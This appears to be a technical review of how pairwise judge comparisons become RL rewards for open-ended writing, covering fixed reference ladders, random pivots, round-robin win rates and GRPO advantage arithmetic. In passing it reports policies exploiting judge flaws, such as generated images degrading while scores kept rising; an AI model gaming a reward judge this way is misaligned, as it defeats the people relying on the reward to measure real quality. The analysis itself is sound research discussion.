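# Fixed reference responses versus within-group comparison as rewards for open-ended writing

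## How a comparison between two texts becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response receives a numerical reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded responses more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. This method suits mathematics and programming because a short program can compute the reward by checking the final answer against the known one or running the code on a set of tests. Nobody can write such a program for a short story. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) places tasks on a spectrum from mathematics and code, through questions with loosely structured answers, to creative writing and long dialogues, where quality is a matter of human preference.

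For tasks at that far end, developers usually use another language model as the judge instead of a human reader. In a common 2025 and 2026 setup, the judge compares two texts and picks the better one. Each response from the model being trained is compared with either a fixed text chosen before training or another response that the model has just written to the same prompt. This choice affects the cost, how finely the reward distinguishes between responses, which of the judge's biases enter the reward, and whether the reward still provides a useful training signal once the model has improved.

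The policy is the model being trained, and the judge is the model that reads two or more texts and picks the best. A group is the set of responses that the policy samples for one prompt in one training step. The judge that Jia and colleagues trained writes out principles for the prompt, then critiques both texts, then scores each from 0 to 10. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a general-purpose model as the judge and records only a win, a tie or a loss. Judges are also fallible. In *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), model verdicts on travel plans and research reports agreed with human ones in 73.9% of cases.

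### From a reward to an update

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and credits the policy with what it earns beyond the prediction. GRPO does without that network and takes the group's average reward as the expectation. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

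$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token of the response gets this same number. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to its size. (The full algorithm also limits the size of each step and penalises drift away from an earlier copy of the model.)

If four responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the differences from it are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The squared differences average 0.05, so the standard deviation is 0.224. Dividing the differences by this gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Software that divides by three instead of four when averaging the squares gives ±1.16 and ±0.39. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on conventions like this one. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid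 dividing by zero when all four rewards are equal. The advantages are then all zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

In this calculation, a response's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. Adding 5 to all four rewards, or halving them, doesn't change it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason people often run GRPO with many samples per prompt. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 per question, while work on open-ended text tends to use fewer, often 8 or 16.

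### Scores for one text at a time

The simplest way to assign rewards is pointwise scoring, in which a scorer rates each response on its own and returns a number. The scorer may be a general language model given a marking scheme, or a reward model, which is a network trained on human choices between pairs of responses to score a single response. A group of sixteen responses requires sixteen separate evaluations.

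The criticism of this method is that scores bunch together as the policy improves and its responses to a prompt become more alike. Zhang and colleagues describe scores falling in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale with a maximum of 1. When they scored the same group repeatedly, a response's score varied about as much as scores differed between responses.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse, because it magnifies scoring errors when the scores are close together. Suppose the four scores had been 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88. The spread would be a tenth of what it was, but the advantages would still be ±1.34 and ±0.45. If the scorer then reread the second response and scored it 0.04 higher, its advantage would rise from −0.45 to +0.82, level with the best response, and the update would reinforce a text it should have discouraged. The same error in the original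 group would raise the advantage only to −0.32.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "illusory advantage". The paper studies image generation and shows that the size of the GRPO update includes a factor of one over the group's standard deviation. The damage is easy to see in images, which turned oversaturated or unnaturally dark while their scores kept rising.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each score as true quality plus noise, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$. Dividing a prompt's scores by their standard deviation scales quality and noise by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. But the division does change the weight of each prompt, so that one whose scores differ only by noise affects the policy as much as one with real differences in quality. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter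 Llama model with and without the division. Dropping it raised the win rate on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error bars overlap slightly, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference in mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

Part of the complaint can therefore be fixed without comparing texts, although the textbook notes that prompts on which only a rare response succeeds then count for less. Wang and colleagues would answer that smaller steps still lead towards an unreliable score. That seems right, so the main issue is the quality of the scores.

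Reward models are trained on choices between two responses, so *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that they should be better at judging which response is better than at judging by how much. It keeps the pointwise scorer but uses only the order of the scores. The best response in the group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are spaced evenly between them. On summarisation and chat, with policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this beat ordinary GRPO at most stages of training. It doesn't help when a group's order is mostly noise, because a near-tie gets the same step as a clear win. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the scorer too, using a ranking model that reads several responses together and outputs an order, on the reasoning that separate scores lack any context for comparison.

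### The chance of winning a comparison

Reading two texts together is the smallest case of this. Write $p(y, y')$ for the probability that the judge prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for the same prompt. It is a probability because the judge is itself a language model whose verdict can change from one run to the next. The standard model of such probabilities, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives every text a single quality $q$ and lets the outcome depend only on the difference:

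$$p(y, y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q(y) - q(y'))}}.$$

Two texts of equal quality each win half the time. A text that leads by 1 in quality wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 3 wins 95%. The model doesn't account for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or for answers that depend on which text comes first, though real judges show both faults.

With $p$ in hand, the two rewards at issue take a line each. Against a fixed anchor $a$, a text chosen before training, the reward is

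$$r_i = p(y_i, a).$$

In a round-robin, where every response meets every other, it is the average chance of winning:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} p(y_i, y_j).$$

Wang and colleagues use this second form with verdicts instead of probabilities, so a response's reward is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages a learned preference score in the same way, then applies the ordinary GRPO normalisation to that average.

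If the Bradley-Terry model held and the anchor were well placed, anchor and round-robin rewards would give nearly the same advantages. For example, suppose four responses have qualities 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the anchor has quality 1.5. The anchor rewards are 0.18, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.82, which give advantages of ±1.32 and ±0.51. The round-robin rewards are 0.15, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.85, which give advantages of ±1.33 and ±0.48. An anchor far above or below the whole group would do worse because nearly all the rewards would be equal, which is called saturation.

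The two methods start to differ when the judge only picks a winner for each pair. Suppose it always picks the better text. The anchor then beats two of the four responses and loses to the other two, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the policy can't learn which of the two winning responses was better. The round-robin gives win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which rank all four responses. This report uses "reward resolution" to mean how many of the quality differences within a group the reward can express. The round-robin needs six comparisons instead of four, and this difference grows quickly with group size.

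Wang and colleagues see it as a strength of win rates that they spread across the range from 0 to 1, while pointwise scores bunch together. The spread alone proves little, because random verdicts produce it too. If a judge tosses a coin to compare four equally good responses, their win rates still differ from one half by a root mean square of about 0.29, compared with 0.37 when a judge perfectly ranks four distinct responses. GRPO then rescales both groups to the same spread. Win rates avoid the illusory advantage only if the judge's verdicts on close pairs are more reliable than the small differences between pointwise scores. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both believe they are, but this needs to be tested for each judge.

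### Three kinds of opponent

The training recipes of 2025 and 2026 compare a response with one of three kinds of opponent. The first is a fixed anchor, usually written by another model, as were most of the texts that Lei and colleagues prepared for each prompt. The second is a pivot, a response from the current policy that the judge compares with each of the others in its group. Jia and colleagues pick the pivot at random. Zhang and colleagues, in one of the schemes they tested, use the response that the policy produces when it always takes the most probable next token. The third kind is the rest of the group, either all of it in a round-robin or part of it in a tournament, such as a knockout cup, that skips most of the pairings.

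Across the papers, "anchor" and "reference" can each mean either a text from outside or a response from the current policy. *RRC* (2026) uses both "reference anchors" and "on-policy anchors" in a single passage. *RankBuffer* (2026) also uses "anchors" for stored responses to a prompt, ordered from worst to best, in a buffer that changes during training. Nearly every paper also mentions a "reference model", which is usually the earlier copy of the policy in GRPO's drift penalty and is unrelated to judging, except in *RRC*, where the reference policy writes the reference anchors.

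| Opponent | Comparisons for a group of 16 | Names in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor | 16 | "reference" (Lei and colleagues), "reference anchor" (*RRC*) |
| Pivot | 15 | "reference" (Jia and colleagues), "quality anchor" (Zhang and colleagues), "on-policy anchor" (*RRC*) |
| Whole group, round-robin | 120 | "round-robin" (Zhang and colleagues), "pairwise win rate" (Wang and colleagues) |

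The counts assume that the judge sees each pair once, in one order.

It is tempting to call the fixed anchor an absolute reward and the round-robin a relative one. Under GRPO both are relative, because the algorithm subtracts the group's mean whatever the rewards were. In a group of two it goes further: unless the rewards are equal, the better response gets +1 and the other −1, however large or small the gap. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that for such groups the reward part of the objective amounts to a pairwise preference between outputs. The kinds of opponent differ in which texts the judge sees together. With a fixed anchor it never sees two of the policy's responses side by side, and GRPO ranks them through their separate results against a common opponent. (Two of the recipes depart from plain GRPO. Lei and colleagues trained mainly with PPO, and Jia and colleagues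 set the advantage directly to +1 or −1.)

Subtracting the mean also affects the two kinds of reward differently. When a reward depends only on its own response, as with a fixed anchor, the subtraction reduces noise and leaves the direction of the average update unchanged. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this no longer holds when the reward depends on the rest of the group, because GRPO then also credits a response for lowering the rewards of the others. The effect is harmful for diversity bonuses, the paper's main subject, but mild for win rates. One response's win is another's loss, so the win rates in a group always add up to the same total, and the subtraction only strengthens the win-rate term by a factor of $G/(G-1)$, or 8/7 in a group of eight. That matters only when a developer adds another reward to the win rate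 and wants to keep the two in proportion. The paper's proposed correction for diversity bonuses, which credits each response with its effect on the group's total, would cancel the training signal from win rates because their total is constant.

Because the rewards in a round-robin have a constant total, their average stays at one half however much the policy improves, and the reward curve that developers normally watch during training is flat. Against a fixed anchor, the curve rises as the policy gets better at beating that text.

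## Writing-RL and the use of fixed reference texts

Once the policy beats a fixed reference almost every time, the reward barely distinguishes better responses from worse ones. The same happens from the start if the reference is so strong that the policy almost always loses. Lei and colleagues designed Writing-RL to avoid both problems. Each prompt comes with several reference texts ranked by quality, and the policy is compared with a better one each time it wins.

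### Selecting prompts by the gap to a better text

The method starts from two existing sets of writing instructions, originally meant for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. Lei and colleagues collect five texts for each instruction: one from the policy as it stands before training, and one each from Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. A scoring model that specialises in long-form writing grades every text on several criteria and averages the grades. If $s_\pi$ is the policy's score and $s_j$ the score of competitor $j$, the prompt's learning potential is

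$$m = \max_{j} \, (s_j - s_\pi).$$

Writing-RL removes prompts on which every competitor scores badly, because they are often faulty or too hard. It then keeps the 1,500 prompts with the largest gap from each set.

Earlier work usually selected the prompts on which the policy scores lowest. A low score can also mean that nobody could do much better, whereas a large gap shows that some existing model already does. Lei and colleagues compared these selection methods on the WritingBench prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 83.71 on the WritingBench benchmark before training. Training on all the prompts raised its score to 85.91, selecting the lowest-scoring prompts raised it to 86.29, and selecting by gap raised it to 86.98.

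The gap is an imperfect measure of potential. Scores are noisy, so the largest gaps will include many prompts on which the policy's single text scored low by chance, and part of the potential would disappear if the scoring model scored every text again. The same model also scores WritingBench, so selection may favour prompts on which the policy fell short of that model's particular preferences.

### A ladder of references

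During training, Qwen-Plus acts as the judge. It reads the instruction and both texts, with the policy's text second, writes a short explanation and gives a verdict. The reward for response $y$ against reference $a$ is

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the judge prefers } y \\ 0.5 & \text{if it declares a tie} \\ 0 & \text{if it prefers } a. \end{cases}$$

On 300 samples, Qwen-Plus agreed with the majority of five human annotators 75% of the time. Claude 3.7 agreed 82% of the time, but it cost 7.5 times as much per input token and 12.5 times as much per output token. Many writing benchmarks also use Claude and GPT models to score responses, and Lei and colleagues wanted a different model as the training judge.

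The references for a prompt stand in order of their scores, lowest first. The starting policy's own text is usually near the bottom, which lets the policy win some comparisons from the outset. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The policy writes a response to each of the 32 prompts in the batch.
2. The judge compares each response with the current reference for its prompt.
3. The training algorithm updates the policy with the resulting rewards.
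4. Every prompt whose response won moves on to its next reference. A tie or a loss leaves the prompt where it is.

Each prompt advances to higher-scored references independently of the others and never moves back. The references are ordered by pointwise scores, which Lei and colleagues consider too coarse to serve as rewards, so the next reference won't always be harder to beat under the pairwise judge.

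The full recipe raised the Qwen model's average over three writing benchmarks from 82.17 to 84.49, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 84.04 to 87.29. On 100 instructions, human annotators preferred the trained models to their starting versions by 20 and 26 percentage points. Lei and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting Qwen model to imitate the high-quality references in the training data, and it averaged 82.00. At least for this model, rewarding responses by comparing them with the references worked better than training the model to imitate them.

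Generating five reference texts for every instruction cost about $609 in fees to model providers, more than half of it for Claude's texts. Later training runs can reuse them, while the judge costs about $54 per run. Comparing responses within a group avoids the upfront cost of references, but requires more comparisons at every step if it compares every pair.

### Ablations on Qwen2.5-7B

An ablation changes or removes one component of a method to measure how much that component contributes. Lei and colleagues ran their ablations on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The comparisons of reward type and reference source all used a single fixed reference for each prompt, so they test the use of a fixed reference without the progression to stronger ones.

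| Training setup | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | WritingBench | 83.71 ± 0.10 |
| Pointwise reward | WritingBench | 84.50 ± 0.09 |
| Pairwise, Qwen-Plus references | WritingBench | 86.98 ± 0.23 |
| Pairwise, self-generated references | WritingBench | 86.80 |
| Pairwise, DeepSeek-R1 references | WritingBench | 86.15 |
| Pairwise, best available references | WritingBench | 82.51 |
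| No reinforcement learning | Three-benchmark average | 82.17 ± 0.10 |
| Pairwise, no curriculum | Three-benchmark average | 83.41 ± 0.23 |
| Pairwise, static curriculum | Three-benchmark average | 83.83 ± 0.54 |
| Pairwise, dynamic curriculum (the ladder) | Three-benchmark average | 84.49 ± 0.37 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over three evaluation runs. They reflect random variation in writing and marking the test answers, but not in training, where a second run with the same settings could produce a model that scores differently. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than these figures.

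The pairwise reward beat the pointwise one by 2.48 points, about ten times the larger of the two spreads. But only the pairwise judge saw a reference, so part of the benefit might come from seeing a competent answer to the prompt rather than from the comparison itself. A pointwise judge that also saw the reference would help separate the two explanations, but Lei and colleagues did not test one.

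Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that direct comparison helps in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their pairwise reward model picked the response that people preferred 69.5% of the time on data like its training data and 74.4% of the time on unfamiliar prompts, compared with 65.8% and 70.9% for the pointwise model. On RewardBench, an easier public test, both scored about 91%. An advantage of three or four percentage points is real but modest, so the reference may matter as well.

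Lei and colleagues conclude that weak references, such as the policy's own early texts, saturate quickly and halt progress, while very strong ones make wins too rare and training unstable. The scores support only the claim about strong references. The run with self-generated references finished 0.65 points ahead of the run with DeepSeek-R1 references and 0.18 points behind the run with Qwen-Plus references, a gap smaller than the spread of the Qwen-Plus result alone. If self-generated references had halted progress early, that run should have finished well behind.

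The near-tie may be partly because the two sets of references hardly differ in strength. Qwen-Plus scores 77.62 on WritingBench, six points below the policy before RL training. That comparison is a little unfair to Qwen-Plus, because the policy had already trained on WritingBench material and the selected prompts are ones on which the policy does badly. Even so, these results don't show that Qwen-Plus references were much harder to beat. Final scores are also a poor test for a stall. The win rate against each reference over the course of training would be more direct evidence.

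With the best available references, the model's score fell from 83.71 to 82.51. This 1.20-point drop is several times the evaluation spread elsewhere in the table, so something did go wrong in that run, though it is only one run. Sparse wins don't fully explain the drop. If every response lost, the policy would learn nothing and its score would stay the same, so it must have learned from misleading rewards to get worse.

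The curriculum results are less clear. The ladder beat the static curriculum, which split the prompts into two subsets of different difficulty, by 0.66 points. The two spreads, combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, come to about 0.65, so this lead could easily be chance. The ladder's lead of 1.08 points over no curriculum looks more reliable, at about two and a half times the combined spread for that comparison. Training without a curriculum had already gained 1.24 points over the starting model, slightly more than the ladder added.

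On WritingBench alone, the run with the ladder scored 87.23, only 0.25 more than the run with a single fixed reference from Qwen-Plus. The comparison is rough because the two runs trained on different prompts, but it suggests that one suitable reference does nearly as well as five over a run of this length.

### How quickly a reference saturates

Suppose a group has eight responses, the judge declares only wins and losses, and each response has the same chance $w$ of beating the reference, independently of the others. All eight then get the same reward with probability

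$$w^8 + (1-w)^8.$$

| Chance of beating the reference | All eight rewards equal | Exactly one loser |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 16.8% | 33.6% |
| 95% | 66.3% | 27.9% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 7.5% |

At a win chance of 95%, the policy learns nothing from about two groups in three, and at 99% from more than nine in ten. Larger groups help up to a point. With sixteen responses per group, the figure at 95% falls to 44%. If the reference is too strong, the same arithmetic applies to losses, so at a 5% win chance the policy also learns nothing from about two groups in three.

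The groups that still produce a signal are a problem too. At 95%, five in six of them have exactly one loser. The mean reward in such a group is 7/8 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8$, or 0.331, so the loser's advantage is

$$\frac{0 - 7/8}{\sqrt{7}/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65,$$

while each winner gets +0.38. In an evenly split group, every advantage would be +1 or −1. GRPO therefore makes its largest single correction in exactly the groups where a verdict is most likely to be an accident. Suppose all eight responses are better than the reference and the judge gets one comparison in twenty wrong. The win chance is then 95%, every loser is a mistake, and the policy learns to avoid a text that was as good as the rest.

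With a very strong reference, by contrast, only one response in a group of eight may win. GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, so if it won by accident, the update strongly reinforces an ordinary response. Something similar may explain why the best available references made the Qwen model worse. The distortion would have been milder there, because Lei and colleagues trained mainly with PPO, which doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation. PPO subtracts the reward predicted by a second network, the critic. If the critic is accurate and the chance of winning is 5%, a win gets an advantage of about 0.95, nearly twice the 0.5 it would get if the chance were 50%. Lei and colleagues' GRPO run with the full ladder averaged 84.51, almost the same as PPO's 84.49.

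The human evaluation gives a rough idea of whether the self-generated references could have saturated. If its margins are wins minus losses, and a tie counts as half a win, the fully trained models beat their starting versions about 60% and 63% of the time. At those rates, only about 2% of groups of eight would have equal rewards. The training judge may well have favored the trained policy more often than the annotators did, since the policy was optimized against that judge, and the policy could average 63% while always winning on some prompts. But references from the starting policy still seem to have been far from saturated when training stopped.

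### Promotion after a single win

The ladder's rule is lenient, because a single win permanently retires a reference. A training run of about 400 steps with 32 prompts per step makes roughly 12,800 comparisons. With 1,500 prompts, each prompt comes up eight or nine times, or about four times if the run draws on both sets.

With a noisy judge, a prompt can move up even if the writing hasn't improved. Suppose the reference is always better, but the judge mistakenly prefers the policy's text a quarter of the time. Over eight visits, the chance of at least one undeserved promotion is 90%, and the average prompt moves up about two references. A quarter is probably too high, because the judge's 25% disagreement with the annotators includes close calls on which people also differ, and placing the policy's text second makes accidental wins rarer. At an error rate of 10%, the chance of an undeserved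 promotion is still 57%.

How much this matters depends on the distance between references. If a step cuts the win chance from 50% to 20%, most groups of eight will still contain both wins and losses. But a few lucky steps could bring a prompt to its strongest reference early, and training against only those references damaged the policy. The ladder's good overall result suggests that such cases were rare or tolerable.

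A stricter rule that required two wins in a row would reduce mistaken promotions but slow down deserved ones. A judge with a 25% error rate would promote a prompt by mistake on only 6% of pairs of visits. But a prompt on which the policy had a true 50% chance of winning would need six visits on average to advance one place, and most prompts would stay near the bottom of the list. Judging several responses on each visit would give a firmer basis for promotion, provided the rule used their overall win rate. If one winner out of eight were enough, a prompt on which each response had a 10% chance of winning would be promoted on 57% of visits.

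When the policy's response beats a prompt's last reference, the algorithm keeps that reference in place. The prompt then has a fixed reference, and the arithmetic above applies as the policy improves. These runs were too short to test this properly. Reaching the last of a prompt's five references takes four wins, which at a 50% chance of winning means eight visits on average, and each prompt received only about that many. A longer run would need new references from stronger models, or an opponent that improves along with the policy.

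### References in related recipes

*R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, keeps the reward of 1, 0.5 or 0 but replaces the ladder with one high-quality reference per prompt, used throughout training. For research reports, the team asks Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 for a response and keeps the one that scores best on a rubric, a set of written criteria. For creative writing, they use the references that came with the dataset.

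This setup is close to the "best available" one that failed in Writing-RL, but here it worked. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's WritingBench score rose from 71.84 to 78.42 with PPO and to 77.87 with GRPO. Pointwise rewards raised it only to 73.42 and 75.20, respectively, although the pairwise judge again had the advantage of a reference. Strong references are evidently not harmful in themselves. The Qwen3 model had easier gains to make because it had not been fine-tuned for writing, which may have helped. The different judge and prompts may also have helped.

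(Scores from the two papers aren't comparable, even on the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues give 78.20 for a 7-billion-parameter Writing-RL model, where Lei and colleagues report 87.23.)

Liu and colleagues also add a second reward for the reasoning that their model writes before its final text. A judge checks each passage in which the model criticises its draft. A passage earns +1 if it identifies a real problem, proposes a suitable revision and the final text carries it out, and otherwise −1. The average over all passages is $R_p$. If $R_a$ is the result against the reference, the total reward is

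$$R = \begin{cases} 0.25\,R_a + 0.75\,R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } R_a = 0. \end{cases}$$

This gives winning responses in the same group different rewards, so the group still provides a training signal when every response beats a weak reference. But a response that beats the reference now earns less than one that loses if fewer than a third of its self-criticism passages pass the check. If none pass, it earns −0.5, compared with 0 for losing. The extra reward raised the fully trained model from 82.22 to 83.80 on WritingBench and shortened its reasoning by about 20%.

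Pairwise-RL, the method of Xu, Zuo and colleagues, takes its anchors from the starting model. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a pointwise reward model picks the best one as the anchor. During training, the reward is the judge's probability that the new response is better than the anchor, averaged over both orders of presentation. If the two texts are identical, the reward is exactly 0.5.

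The paper includes a direct test of anchor strength, on a mixture of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge, language and instruction-following tasks:

| Anchor | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 responses | 40.1 |
| A single response | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Stronger anchors helped up to a point. Xu, Zuo and colleagues attribute the decline after 30 responses to the reward model, whose highest scores become less reliable as it chooses among more responses. They think a single response did poorly because its quality is uneven, with some prompts getting a good anchor and others a bad one, so the same reward reflects different levels of quality. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report the spread of these scores, which differ by at most 2.5 points. The test also provides little evidence about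 stories or essays.

Using a probability as the reward avoids the exact ties that win-or-lose verdicts produce. Under the Bradley-Terry model, four responses that lead the anchor by 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 in quality get rewards of 0.953, 0.971, 0.982 and 0.989. These rewards preserve the order of the responses but differ by less than 0.04. Xu, Zuo and colleagues regard this compression as useful because PPO then makes only small updates on prompts the policy already handles well, which leaves less room to exploit the judge's flaws. GRPO would undo the compression because it divides by the standard deviation, which turns the four rewards into advantages of −1.52, −0.21, 0.61 and 1.12. The judge's probabilities would therefore need to be reliable to within about 0.01.

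Fixed anchors also complicate the training of PPO's critic, which has to predict a reward that depends on a text the policy never sees. When Xu, Zuo and colleagues showed the critic the anchor, scores rose by 2.3 to 3.1 points in five of six areas and fell by 0.4 in the sixth. The critic in the comparison condition was also trained on rewards from a less accurate pointwise model, so the anchor may not explain the whole difference. A ladder makes the reward even harder to predict, because each promotion lowers the expected reward for the same response. GRPO avoids the problem if every response in the group is compared with the same reference.

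Large released models have been trained with similar rewards. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), each open-ended question has a reference answer, and the policy's response earns −1, 0 or 1 for being worse than, similar to or better than it. Under GRPO's normalisation, this is equivalent to 0, 0.5 and 1. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) uses a pairwise judge's probability as the reward for tasks such as creative writing and summarisation. It reports steadier training when these tasks are mixed with ones that have checkable answers, possibly because the pairwise judge produces fewer extreme scores.

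Rubric-ARM replaces the stored text with one that changes during training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to judge pairs of responses by it. To train a policy, they have it write one response by always taking the most probable next token, then sample further responses and compare each with the first. The judge reads every pair in both orders. A response earns 1 for winning both times, 0 for losing both times and 0.5 if the verdict changes with the order. In Writing-RL, 0.5 means the judge declared a tie.

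In the terms used here, this opponent is a pivot. Because it comes from the current policy, it improves as the policy does and doesn't depend on a finite list of references. Xu, Liu and colleagues used GRPO to raise a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on instruction-following and chat benchmarks from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 using RM-R1, another reasoning judge. That result compares the judges, so it doesn't show whether the changing opponent did better than a fixed one would have.

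## Writing-Zero and the use of one sampled response as the opponent

Rubric-ARM picks its pivot by a fixed rule, whereas Jia and colleagues' algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), picks one response at random from the group as the opponent for all the others.

The paper describes two models trained with BRPO, mainly on Chinese writing prompts. Writing-Zero starts from Qwen3-32B-Base, which has only learned to continue text, and is trained with reinforcement learning without first imitating example answers. Writing-R1 starts from an in-house model that had already been trained to imitate example answers.

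### How BRPO assigns advantages

For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses and the algorithm picks one of them as the pivot. The judge reads each response next to the pivot and scores both. If $S_i$ is the response's score and $S_{\text{ref}}$ the pivot's, the advantage is

$$A_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \text{ in every vote} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

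A vote is one reading of the pair by the judge. One version of Writing-Zero used two votes per pair. The size of the lead doesn't affect the reward, and BRPO skips GRPO's normalisation. Taken literally, the rule also gives the pivot −1, because a score can't exceed itself. The calculations below assume the pivot gets −1.

A filter then removes lopsided groups. BRPO drops a prompt from the batch if

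$$\frac{\left|\sum_i A_i\right|}{16} > 0.6.$$

Jia and colleagues added this because nearly every response gets the same verdict when compared with an unusually strong or weak pivot. The policy might also learn to react to a superficial quirk of that pivot.

A single pivot splits the group into only two classes, so the reward is as coarse as a win-or-lose verdict against a fixed anchor. However, a response's advantage, averaged over all possible pivots, rises with its win rate. Suppose the judge always ranks the 16 responses in the same order. Before filtering, the response in place $j$ then has an average advantage of $1 - j/8$, which runs from 0.875 for the best to −1 for the worst. A random pivot therefore gives a noisy estimate of the round-robin reward with fewer comparisons. Because each group has only one pivot, the averaging happens over the course of training, as similar texts are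 compared with different pivots.

### Why the opponent comes from the current group

Jia and colleagues first considered using one of the better responses from an earlier group as the opponent. They rejected this because the policy improves during training, so an older response soon becomes too weak an opponent. Picking the best response would also require ranking the earlier group, which they thought would take an extra pointwise reward model. They give no numbers for the comparison, so it's unclear how quickly the older responses became too easy to beat. An earlier response is useful only if it answers the same prompt, so it might date from the policy's previous pass through the data.

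The worry that fixed references become too easy to beat is more serious here than it was for Writing-RL. Writing-RL started with a policy that could already write fairly well, and references from that starting policy still seemed far from saturated at the end of training. Writing-Zero starts with a model that scores 1.23 on the in-house writing test and finishes at 3.84, so its early responses would probably have become easy opponents well before the end. *RRC* makes the opposite objection, that the standard of comparison keeps changing when the opponent comes from the current policy.

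### Do the advantages average to zero?

Jia and colleagues justify leaving out the normalisation by saying that BRPO's advantages already have an expected value of zero. Their reasoning is presumably that the pivot and the other responses come from the same policy, so either is equally likely to win a comparison, and the +1s and −1s balance out.

The balance requires that whenever one text loses, the other would have won if their roles had been reversed. Ties break this condition because BRPO gives a tied response −1 whichever of the two texts is the pivot. If a share $t$ of comparisons end in a tie or a split vote, a response wins with probability $(1-t)/2$, and its expected advantage is

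$$\frac{1-t}{2} - \frac{1+t}{2} = -t.$$

The pivot's own −1 lowers the group's average a little further. With one vote per pair, $t$ may be small, because the judge gives decimal scores and exact ties are probably rare. (A judge that favours whichever text comes first or second would also upset the balance, and the judge's training included a correction for this.)

Two votes make the shift much larger. If each reading independently favours a response with probability $p$, the response wins both with probability $p^2$, and its expected advantage is $2p^2 - 1$. For two equally good texts, that is −0.5. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a split vote should earn 0 instead. Scoring it as 0 would restore the balance, since the expected advantage would be

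$$p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - 1,$$

which is exactly what a single vote gives on average, with half the variance.

A negative average mainly makes updates noisier. If every response gets the same extra −0.5, the effect cancels out over many samples, because discouraging all responses equally pushes the policy in no particular direction. A negative average may also slightly favour longer responses. GRPO's standard formula divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so the same −1 discourages each token less in a long response. This would apply to BRPO if it keeps that division.

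Even without ties, the average advantage is zero only across many groups. If the pivot is the fifth-best response in a group of 16, four responses get +1 and the other twelve, including the pivot, get −1, so the group's mean is −0.5. GRPO would convert these rewards into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, which average to zero within the group. In BRPO, other groups with weaker pivots offset the negative mean. But BRPO also keeps every advantage between −1 and +1, which helps with a judge that makes as many mistakes as this one. GRPO would give the only losing response in a group of 16 an advantage of −3.87.

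### How many groups the filter removes

Sixteen values of +1 or −1 always add up to an even number, so a threshold of 0.6 removes groups whose total is at least 10 in either direction. With a perfectly consistent judge that never declares a tie, the pivot's place in the ranking determines the total:

| Pivot's rank in the group | Responses that get +1 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 to 3 | −16 to −10 | Dropped |
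| 5 to 13 | 4 to 12 | −8 to +8 | Kept |
| 14 to 16 | 13 to 15 | +10 to +14 | Dropped |

BRPO therefore discards the group for seven of the 16 possible pivots. If the pivot scored 0 against itself, the number would be six. The filter acts only after the policy has generated all 16 responses and the judge has made 15 comparisons. BRPO therefore needs about 27 comparisons on average for each group it keeps, which is less than a quarter of the number a round-robin needs.

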